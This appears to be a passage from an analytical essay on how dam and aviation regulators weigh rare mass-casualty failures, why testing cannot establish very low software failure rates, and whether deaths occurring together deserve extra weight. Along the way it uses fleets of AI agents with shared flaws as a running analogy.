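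If the imaginary dam's owner has installed the filter, strengthening the dam as well would save a further 0.0004 lives a year. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million, so the improvement would be worth about $4,000 a year, not counting damage to property.

Under 2003 guidance from the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), the owner of a dam whose risk is just below the limit should generally be willing to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit from reducing it further. For a benefit worth about $4,000 a year, this would justify spending about $40,000 a year, roughly the annual interest on $1 million at 4%. Far below the limit, the multiplier falls to about three. FERC has no required multiplier but strongly recommends calculating the ratio of cost to benefit. It does not accept an owner's lack of money as a reason not to reduce a risk, although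 it may allow more time.

The multiplier depends on how close the dam is to the limit, not on whether the lives saved would have been lost together. Two dams with equal expected deaths would get the same multiplier even if one had many small failure modes and the other had a single enormous one.

FERC also considers the number of possible deaths in ALARP decisions, as part of a factor it calls "societal concerns". Its examples of such concerns include dams with a failure mode that could kill more than 100 people. If these concerns are high, FERC says that owners would normally need to reduce the risk to at least 100 times below the line. For the imaginary dam, that would mean 0.00001 lives a year instead of 0.001. At 100 deaths, a line with slope 2 that started at the same point would also be 100 times stricter, but FERC's extra requirement does not appear on the graph.

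It is also less certain. FERC gives more weight to cost-effectiveness, the level of risk and the ratio of cost to benefit than to societal concerns. Owners can sometimes address these concerns without reducing the risk, and FERC acknowledges that there is little guidance or precedent on how to take them into account. Two dams with the same numbers might therefore face very different demands.

The Bureau of Reclamation applies ALARP after its engineers have decided whether a dam's main risks justify action. It asks staff to consider useful and fairly cheap improvements even at dams whose risk is well below its guideline, and to look harder for them where a failure could kill more people. It would not rebuild an entire spillway to reduce the yearly chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. The Bureau has applied ALARP to all its dams since 2022. Before that, it applied the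 principle only to dams whose failure was very unlikely but could kill 1,000 people or more.

### Failures that could kill more than 1,000 people

A line with slope 1 requires very low probabilities for the largest accidents. A dam that could kill 10,000 people would have to fail less than once in 10 million years to stay within 0.001 lives a year. ANCOLD doubted that anyone could show that a dam was this safe. Its 1994 guidelines had a line with slope 1 that became flat at 1 in a million a year, and in 2003 it raised the flat part to 1 in 100,000 a year for existing dams. Both parts of the line were ten times stricter for new dams.

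ANCOLD said these flat sections reflected its judgment of the lowest risks that engineers could realistically assure with their knowledge and methods. Without the flat sections, many old dams would have had to be abandoned because they could not be brought up to modern standards. ANCOLD has since replaced the 2003 guidelines but describes the framework as essentially unchanged.

The dam safety regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales called for a critical review, instead of a numerical limit, for existing dams with a failure probability below one in a million and more than 1,000 potential deaths. The review covered each dam's risks and the costs and benefits of reducing them. The Bureau of Reclamation adopted a similar area for such dams on its graph in 2011, and the Corps had one in its 2014 guidelines.

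FERC still has such an area, for failures that could kill 1,000 or more people and have an annual probability below one in a million. FERC decides each of these cases on its merits, examines how confident the engineers are in their estimates and expects full compliance with its essential engineering guidelines. This resembles Bowen's 1975 proposal to require more confidence about potential disasters rather than a lower frequency of them.

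More scrutiny doesn't necessarily mean a stricter limit. Suppose a dam has a one-in-two-million yearly chance of a failure that would kill 6,000 people. Its annualized life loss is 0.003, three times what FERC normally allows. But the dam falls in the special area, where FERC says it might accept a risk above the usual limit if the dam has special benefits, failure is very unlikely and the owner has taken the best available precautions. A dam with the same annualized life loss, but whose failure would kill 60 people, would have to meet the limit unless its circumstances were extraordinary.

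The Bureau of Reclamation removed its special area in 2022 and now uses a single limit line. The line is flat at 1 in 10,000 a year for up to ten deaths. Between ten and 1,000 deaths, it falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, which keeps annualized life loss at 0.001. Above 1,000 deaths, it is flat again at 1 in a million a year.

The following table shows the highest expected deaths per year that each rule permits when a site has only one possible accident.

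| | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guide value (chemical) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Hong Kong (chemical) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | none |
| FERC | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | special review |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Australian limit of 2003 (existing dams) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If a rule penalises larger accidents more heavily, its figures should fall from left to right. Only the Dutch figures fall throughout. Hong Kong's drop to zero above 1,000 deaths. The Bureau's guideline and the Australian limit allow more expected deaths from the largest accidents than from smaller ones. At 10,000 deaths, the Bureau's guideline is ten times more lenient than a line with slope 1, and the Australian limit is 100 times more lenient.

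The first part of the Bureau's line has a similar effect. The Bureau allows a dam that could kill one person only 0.0001 expected deaths a year, a tenth of what it allows a dam that could kill 100. If the two fleets of 1,000 AI agents were dams, the fleet with independent failures, whose victims die one at a time, would look worse. It would exceed the Bureau's guideline by a factor of 10,000, while the fleet with a shared flaw would exceed it by a factor of 1,000.

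The limit is flat below ten deaths to give everybody a basic level of protection, including people in thinly populated valleys. It is also flat above 1,000 deaths because, the Bureau of Reclamation argues, studying or repairing a dam that already has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing brings diminishing returns. Without this second flat part, such dams would compete for money with others that are much more likely to fail and easier to repair.

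Giving priority to dams that are more likely to fail is a reasonable way to spend a fixed budget if repairs there save more lives per dollar. But the expected number of lives saved depends on how many people a failure would kill as well as how likely it is. A cheap repair at a dam that could kill 10,000 people may save more expected lives than an expensive one at a dam that could kill 20, even if the second dam is far more likely to fail. The Bureau's instruction to look harder for practicable improvements at high-consequence dams could lead teams to find such repairs, but it leaves the decision to each team's judgment.

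The Bureau also treats very large, unlikely failures as less urgent in the short term. It notes that temporary measures, such as keeping the water level down until a permanent repair, may be less pressing at a dam that exceeds the limit on expected deaths but not the limit on failure probability. A rare failure is unlikely to happen in the few years before a repair, but if two dams have equal expected deaths, waiting a year leads to the same number of deaths on average at each. Here too, then, the Bureau gives large accidents no additional weight and may give them less.

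### The reasons agencies give

FERC writes that society is generally more averse to one event with many deaths than to many accidents with one or two deaths each, even when the smaller accidents kill more people in total. In 2011, the Bureau of Reclamation gave the same reason for the slope of its line. It pointed out that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day and most of the public will never hear about any of those deaths, while an airliner crash that killed 100 people would be international news.

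News coverage is weak evidence that the public really has this preference, and a limit with slope 1 does not reflect it. Even a regulator who cares only about expected deaths has to lower the permitted probability as the number of deaths rises. The Bureau instead justified lowering it by people's dislike of large accidents.

In 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation gave an additional explanation based on the risk to individuals. The average American's yearly chance of dying from all causes is about 0.009, which is 90 times the chance of failure that the Bureau accepts for a dam with few people below it. The guideline is ten times stricter where a failure could kill 100 people, so dams that could cause mass casualties have to meet a higher standard. The Bureau considers this higher standard more important than the exact slope.

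This account is more accurate than the appeal to aversion. A person who lives below a dam that threatens 100 lives gets better protection than someone below a dam that threatens ten, because making the first dam safer protects more people. This follows from counting every life equally, and is no reason to think that 100 deaths in one flood are worse than 100 deaths in 100 floods.

Other reasons concern the political and economic effects of large accidents. The New South Wales regulator said that the loss of more than 1,000 lives would be seen internationally as a catastrophe, and that the economic cost might force the national government to intervene. In 1995, HSE defined societal risk partly by whether an accident would provoke a social or political response. The Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps add in their joint chapter that when large accidents happen more often than society will tolerate,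 new laws usually follow, as they did for American dams.

These are claims about further harm, which an analyst could try to estimate, but the agencies mostly leave it out of their numerical limits. FERC considers economic and environmental damage but sets no limit for either. Under its line, two dam failures that each killed 500 people would count the same even if one also cut off a region's power and water. FERC does include essential services' strong dependence on a dam among the societal concerns in an ALARP decision.

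An accident at Oroville Dam in California showed how much damage can fall outside such limits. In February 2017 its spillways were badly damaged, and more than 180,000 people had to leave their homes. The dam did not fail, but reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation concluded that the effects of some incidents could rival or exceed those of a dam failure. It now compares incidents by likelihood and economic cost, on a grid with four levels of each, but it has set no numerical threshold for action.

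The last reason for treating the largest failures separately is that their probabilities are hard to estimate. In 2011, the Bureau of Reclamation said that applying its old limit to high-consequence dams had forced engineers to extend their estimates of floods and earthquakes into unreliable ranges. Even after extraordinary effort, estimates for events rarer than about one in a million a year remained extremely uncertain. The Bureau considered forbidding dams that could kill more than a certain number of people, as Hong Kong does with chemical plants, but this might have meant giving up very valuable dams. It also rejected setting a probability below which nobody need consider further improvements.

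ANCOLD used uncertainty about small probabilities to justify a more lenient limit, because owners could not prove that they met a stricter one, whereas FERC uses it to justify closer examination. Neither response depends on deaths in large accidents mattering more. But the same error in a tiny probability has much greater consequences for a dam whose failure could kill 10,000 people than for one that could kill ten, which favours examination over leniency.

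All three US agencies say that their limits are guidelines and that engineers must make a wider case for or against action. The Bureau of Reclamation found it hard to keep using its limits this way. Under its original guidelines, risks just below the limit deserved almost as much attention as those just above it. As staff changed, people began to treat the limit as a strict test and sorted dams by estimated risk in a spreadsheet. Several estimates that had seemed to justify urgent action fell considerably after closer study.

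The Bureau therefore introduced priority ratings that also reflect a dam's condition and the engineers' confidence in the numbers. The Corps's dam safety regulation, USACE (2014), describes five classes of urgency. The most urgent class is for dams that are already on the way to failing or have a very high combination of likelihood of failure and consequences. If a dam in that class threatens few or no lives, the Corps can put it behind dams in the next two classes that threaten more lives.

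None of these ratings covers several dams failing together. The Bureau of Reclamation tracks risk separately for each facility, which may include a main dam and the dikes around the same reservoir. It does not add up the risk from all the dams on a river or the total risk to a city downstream of them. Suppose two dams each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a failure that would kill 900 people, which is just within the guideline. If the same earthquake would break both, there is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,800 deaths, but the Bureau's graph would still show each dam meeting the guideline.

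## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target and the size of the fleet

The Bureau of Reclamation judges each dam separately, but aviation regulators start from all the aircraft of one type and all the hours they will ever fly. Under their best-known target, any failure that would normally destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The target limits the expected number of such failures across a fleet, but not how many can happen on the same day.

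### Where the number comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the target's history in its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British regulators worked out the reasoning in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. At the time, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. The regulators estimated that the aircraft's own systems, such as its controls or electrical power, caused 10% of these accidents, and decided that accidents caused by those systems should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

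To check an aircraft against that total, its maker would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that the systems of an aircraft could cause a catastrophe in no more than 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and kept the number in its 2024 revision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same categories and probabilities. The least certain step is the assumption that an aircraft has 100 possible system failures that could cause a severe accident. If it had 1,000, each as likely as the limit allows, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million flight hours, as often as all causes together did in the 1960s.

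The FAA calls each possibility a failure condition and sets limits according to its severity.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
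| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

Each class must be 100 times rarer than the one above it in the table, but the last class has no maximum number of deaths, so the same limit applies to a failure that kills two people and to one that kills 500. At that rate, an aircraft with 500 people on board has ten times the expected deaths of an aircraft with 50, so the target gives no extra weight to the larger accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to use the same rate for electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

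### Counting the hours of a whole fleet

The FAA also states the target in words, requiring a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers calculate the probability per hour by dividing the number of failures they expect over the fleet's whole life by its total flight hours.

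If 1,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would happen 0.09 times on average over that period, so the chance of it ever happening is about 9%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a similar figure of about 10% for a fleet of this size. They think the limit is reasonable because a safety-critical system is likely to be one of many on the aircraft.

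If all 100 assumed failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average, and its chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore fits the FAA's definition for each condition but not for the whole aircraft. The FAA says its values are not goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft in service, whose safety also depends on its other design rules, have remained acceptably safe.

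The limit also stays the same however many aircraft the manufacturer sells. With 10,000 aircraft, each condition at the limit would happen 0.9 times on average, with a 59% chance of happening at least once. To bring the average back to 0.09, the limit would have to be one in 10 billion hours. The FAA says it aims for no such failure on any airliner the rule covers, but in practice it checks one aircraft type at a time.

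### An AI fleet that takes a billion actions a day

The same arithmetic works for AI if we count actions instead of flight hours. A fleet that takes a billion actions a day takes about 11 trillion in 30 years.

| Chance of harm per action | Average harms per day | Average harms in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 11 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 11,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 11 |
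| 1 in 120 trillion | 0.000008 | 0.09 |

A rate of one in a billion therefore means one harm a day on average. That might be tolerable if each harm is a wrong invoice, but if each is a death, about 365 people die each year. To match the 0.09 events expected for the airliner, the fleet would need a rate of about one in 120 trillion.

The difference comes partly from the unit, because an hour of flight involves many separate steps. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* puts the rate for digital flight controls at around ten inputs a second or more, which is around 36,000 an hour or more. At 36,000 inputs an hour, one failure in a billion hours is one in 36 trillion inputs. If an AI developer offered "one in a billion" per action, the guarantee would be far weaker than the aviation target.

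### The same average with every failure at once

At any moment, about 340 of the 1,000 airliners are in the air. Suppose there is a 1-in-3,800 chance that a fault in their clock software would make every airliner in the air crash on a particular date. The expected number of crashes is 340/3,800, or about 0.09. Divided by 90 million hours, this is about one in a billion per hour, the same as for a part that fails at random.

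If the part fails at random, the chance of losing three or more aircraft in 30 years is about 1 in 9,000. With the clock fault, the chance of losing 340 in a day is 1 in 3,800. As with the two fleets of 1,000 AI agents, the average rate does not show this difference. The severity classes don't show it either. They depend on what happens to one aircraft and the people it endangers, and both failures are in the highest class.

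### Shared causes inside one aircraft

In addition to limiting the rate of catastrophic failures, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so if two backups might fail from the same cause, their failures count as one.

An aircraft might have two control channels, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the one-in-a-billion target. But if 1% of one channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the target.

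To find such causes, manufacturers examine each part of the aircraft for equipment so close together that a leak or fault in one item could damage its neighbours. They study outside events, including bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. They also check whether one mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance could cause failures in several parts that their calculations treat as independent. The FAA lets a manufacturer disregard a single failure if any experienced person would agree that it simply would not happen, but not on the basis of a probability calculation.

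A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations could allow an aircraft into service with a hidden failure that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the rest. In a simple case, if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the other failure must be no more likely than about one in a million per hour, so that the chance of both is no more than about one in a billion per hour.

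All these requirements protect a single aircraft from losing several of its own parts at once, but they do not set a limit for several aircraft failing at once.

### Levels of rigour for software

Software doesn't wear out, but a design fault in it is present in every copy from the first day. Design problems have affected whole types of aircraft in service, including the Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A320. Running two identical computers doesn't protect against a software design fault, since both may make the same mistake on the same input.

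Because nobody can test every possible state of a complex system, the FAA relies on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, the FAA refers manufacturers to an industry standard called DO-178, which has five levels, from E for software with no effect on safety to A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. The levels determine which checks developers must do, but they do not correspond to measured failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults. The requirement therefore would not apply to the clock fault, which the developers would have to catch through their checks.

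### Why testing cannot establish such low rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test software that had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the software would run for 10 billion hours before failing. That would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A reliable estimate requires several failures, so it would take even longer.

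A test without any failures also provides less reassurance than it might seem to. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of perfect operation, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion. A shorter test could give an observer the same confidence only if they had strong reasons to trust the program before the test began.

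Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones tend to appear first. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite evidence from some large systems that about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long test would show that it hadn't.

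Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli show that without independence the chance of failure could be as high as 1% an hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle, much as some tasks are hard for every AI model.

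Longer experiments might not reveal the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the true failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

A good development record has similar limits. If a method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11-in-12 chance that it will succeed in the next. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too large to support a claim of one in a billion. Mathematical proofs can rule out particular errors, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may omit something that matters in the real world.

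An AI fleet gains experience much faster than a fleet of aircraft. Three days without harm would be enough to establish with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below one in a billion actions, although people would bear the risk during the trial. Establishing a rate below one in 120 trillion would take about 1,000 years without harm. Both figures assume that actions cause harm independently, so they don't apply to a shared flaw whose trigger has not yet occurred.

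### The debate since 1993

Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also reject the idea that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit, because a simple reactor shutdown system and a national air traffic control network allow very different amounts of evidence.

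Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are so unlikely to require it that a developer who only follows them may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for aircraft software.

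Some engineers conclude from these limits that failure probabilities for design faults encourage self-delusion, and that developers should use better methods without attaching numbers to them. Others have defended DO-178 by citing the impossibility of proving that a system meets the aviation target. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can decide which practices are better without some estimate of how often approved systems will fail.

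They suggest treating good development practice as evidence that a program may have no dangerous faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. This suits shared faults well. For the clock software, the important question is how likely the fault is to exist, since all 340 aircraft will crash if it does.

Doubt about a safety claim can add much more to the estimated risk than the claimed accident rate does. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a chance of one in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which group a new type belongs to faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

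Strigini recommends also making a more modest claim that would still hold if the main one failed. If engineers could show that even the bad types had at most a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident per flight, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Safe operation under strict monitoring would reduce the doubt further, because frequent accidents would soon show that a type was bad. Monitoring would not reveal the clock fault, because every flight before the critical date would be normal.

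## Whether deaths at the same time deserve extra weight in themselves

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target treats 340 crashes on one day the same as 340 crashes on separate days. The Dutch limit for chemical plants is stricter about deaths that happen together, since an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. Setting aside the further damage that large accidents cause, such a rule is justified only if deaths are worse because they happen together. That is puzzling from a victim's point of view, since dying is no worse for one person if strangers die in the same minute.

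Public reactions seem to support giving extra weight to deaths that happen at the same time. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. Austria observed two days of mourning after the train accident, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Few people would use that word for the road deaths, which had been falling for years. But mourning shows how much an event shocks people, and the same people might decide on reflection that the road deaths were the greater loss.

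### What people choose when researchers ask them

Psychologists and economists have asked people this directly, and Rheinberger and Treich review the results. The clearest test is a 1995 survey about the London Underground by Jones-Lee and Loomes. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. The first question involved no gamble, so attitudes to risk did not affect the answers. But some people may have judged the separate accidents worse because they thought a railway with a string of fatal accidents must be badly run.

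In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though making the large accidents rarer would have reduced expected deaths by 10%. In a 2012 study of traffic safety, Carlsson and colleagues found a similar preference among the Swedish public. Among public administrators, about 40% gave priority to large accidents, about 40% gave priority to small ones, and the rest had no preference.

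Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006) and Rheinberger (2010) used a more elaborate method to measure how much each additional death counts. A respondent might compare two projects. The first has even chances of 0 or 50 deaths, and the second has even chances of 30 deaths or some other number, which the respondent chooses to make the projects equally bad. If the respondent chooses 14, the researcher replaces the 0 with 14 and asks again. A respondent who then chooses 33 regards the next 19 deaths as no worse than the first 14. In both studies, most people gave answers like these, implying that each additional death counted for less.

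Other researchers have found the opposite. In 1991, Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French officials what chance of an accident killing 100 people, or 1,000, would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident killing ten. Anyone who cared only about expected deaths would have answered one in 100 and one in 1,000. The officials' answers showed a strong aversion to the larger accidents. But they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints on their decisions in mind.

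In 2006, Itaoka and colleagues studied how much people would pay to reduce the risk of death from power generation, and found an aversion to large accidents. Their respondents paid attention to how many people a nuclear accident would kill but not to how likely it was. This is different from giving large accidents extra weight when expected deaths are equal, because people who ignore probabilities will worry about a large accident however rare it is, and would presumably worry less after thinking about the odds.

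Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from 16 publications. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed.

### What lies behind the answers

The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several of the studies probably measured something other than a view about deaths that happen together. In one experiment by Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer with a limited supply of serum can give everyone the same dose, which reduces each person's risk to 10%, or give it all to the 50 people in the north, which reduces their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners' at 15%. Expected deaths are ten either way. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

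Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely, but no respondent could have noticed the difference. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The islanders' case is good evidence that people dislike abandoning the south, but we can learn very little from it about how they judge large accidents.

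The same doubt applies to one result on the other side. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and a small independent risk to everyone in it, for example a 1% risk each in a group of 100. The review reports that 100 of 118 respondents preferred the certain death. With independent risks, there is a 26% chance of two or more deaths, but a large number is almost impossible, so it is doubtful that the respondents were trying to avoid a catastrophe. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

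People's willingness to gamble with lives also depends on how the choice is worded. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that threatened 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants when the results were described as lives saved, but by only 22% when they were described as deaths. When Druckman later described both the lives saved and the deaths, 43% chose it. An attitude that changes this much with the wording gives a regulator little guidance.

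All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Researchers can use real stakes if they study money. Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike others at the same time, so a shared loss seemed easier to bear. How far this applies to deaths is uncertain.

Respondents in Rheinberger's study of road accidents also said they would hold a planner accountable for many small accidents but saw rare large ones as random. If a flaw in an AI model had caused the large accident, people might well blame its developer, and that could change their preference between many small accidents and a rare large one.

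Governments sometimes act as if people were strongly averse to accidents that kill many at once. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan for a liquefied gas terminal at Oxnard, California. The applicant's consultants found the risk to the community very low, but also mentioned an extremely improbable accident that could kill up to 70,000 people. After that figure entered the political debate, the state required a remote site. The surveys undermine the claim, made by FERC among others, that society in general minds one large accident more than many small ones, although they do not rule out such an aversion when tens of thousands could die.

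### Two people and a coin

The public's preferences could be mistaken. Philosophers and economists have tried to settle whether simultaneous deaths deserve extra weight by using simple cases, such as one that Rheinberger and Treich adapt from the economist Peter Diamond. In this case, a coin toss decides what happens to two people, Ann and Bob, under three different arrangements.

| | Heads | Tails |
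|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| One at random | Ann lives, Bob dies | Bob lives, Ann dies |
| Bob doomed | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann lives, Bob dies |

The average number of deaths is one in every row, but both people can die only in the shared-fate row. A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being in each outcome and then averages over the outcomes. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, all three arrangements have a value of 1, so the utilitarian is indifferent among them.

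People who hold an "ex ante" view judge a risk only by each person's own prospects beforehand. They can object to dooming Bob. But Ann and Bob each have an even chance of survival both when they share a fate and when one dies at random, so on this view those arrangements are equally good. An ex ante view therefore cannot give extra weight to deaths that happen together.

Fleurbaey argues in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) that this restriction leads to strange conclusions. Suppose that a change in the climate will either benefit people near the poles and hurt people near the equator or do the reverse, and that either outcome will make the distribution of well-being much worse. Everyone's prospects beforehand might still be as good as they were without the change. An egalitarian who looked only at prospects would then call the change harmless, even though they knew it was certain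 to turn out badly.

Fleurbaey instead values each final outcome as a whole, then averages those values across the possible outcomes. The value of an outcome is the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it. One way to calculate this is to average the square roots of people's well-being and square the result. If Ann lives (well-being 1) and Bob dies (well-being 0), the average of √1 and √0 is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. This is lower than their average well-being of 0.5, and the difference is a penalty for inequality. When both live or both die, there is no inequality to penalize.

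Bommier and Zuber proposed a function that can favour either side, depending on a number called ε. In these life-or-death cases, an outcome with n survivors has the value

(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε

When ε is 0.5, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5, so going from two survivors to one is a loss of 0.5, while the death of the last survivor is a loss of 1. If ε is negative, the second survivor adds more value than the first, which reverses the ranking of arrangements.

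| Method | Shared fate | One at random | Bob doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante, with square roots | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey, with square roots | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row. Fleurbaey's method ranks the shared fate highest, and Bommier and Zuber's ranks it lowest when ε is positive. A mathematical function can therefore give simultaneous deaths either extra weight or less weight, but someone has to choose the function.

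Bommier and Zuber's function also has odd effects in large groups, because each additional survivor is worth (1 − ε) times as much as the one before. Even with an ε of 0.01, the thousandth survivor is worth only about 1/23,000 as much as the first, so a single death among 1,000 people would hardly count. A much smaller ε avoids this, but then the function gives noticeable extra weight only to disasters that kill a large share of everyone alive.

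Any method that gives weight to deaths happening together also makes the value of saving Ann depend on whether Bob is alive, even if nothing anyone does will affect him. With ε = 0.5, saving Ann is worth 1 if Bob is dead and 0.5 if he is alive. Many scholars dislike this feature. Taken literally, it could make today's safety decisions depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that Fleurbaey's approach can ignore the well-being of the dead only if it is utilitarian or uses a special multiplicative formula.

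All of this concerns risks and does not help with the timing of deaths that are certain. Lathrop notes that deaths can be bunched in time, in place, by cause, within one group of people or in one possible outcome. A nuclear accident bunches them in all five ways, while a coal plant's pollution scatters them so widely that nobody can tell which lung diseases it caused. Of these five kinds of bunching, functions of the death toll reflect only bunching in one possible outcome.

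### What the extra weight would cost

Giving extra weight to large accidents can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can prevent either ten expected deaths a year from small accidents or eight from a possible disaster. A regulator who prevents the disaster because its victims would die together accepts two more deaths a year on average. Lathrop points out that any method of evaluating risk other than counting expected deaths is open to this objection. It would be hard to say what anyone gained from the two additional deaths without mentioning some effect the disaster would have had beyond the deaths themselves.

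Another objection is that such a regulator may overrule everybody. In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) imagines three people who eat a raw food, such as unpasteurised milk, that may be contaminated. Eating it safely is worth 1 and dying is worth 0. If the risks are fully correlated, there is a one-in-three chance that all three die. If they are anti-correlated, exactly one will die, but it could be any of them. Regulation would make the food safe but more expensive or less enjoyable, so each person would get a value of 2/3 for certain. A utilitarian is indifferent among the three situations.

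Bovens shows how different concerns break the tie. To represent a wish to avoid catastrophe, he applies the square-root calculation to the average well-being in each possible outcome. The value of the correlated risk then falls to 4/9, while that of the anti-correlated risk stays at 2/3. To represent a dislike of unequal outcomes, he applies the same calculation to the people within each outcome, which gives 2/3 for the correlated risk and 4/9 for the anti-correlated risk. Someone who applies both calculations gets 4/9 for each risk and is indifferent again.

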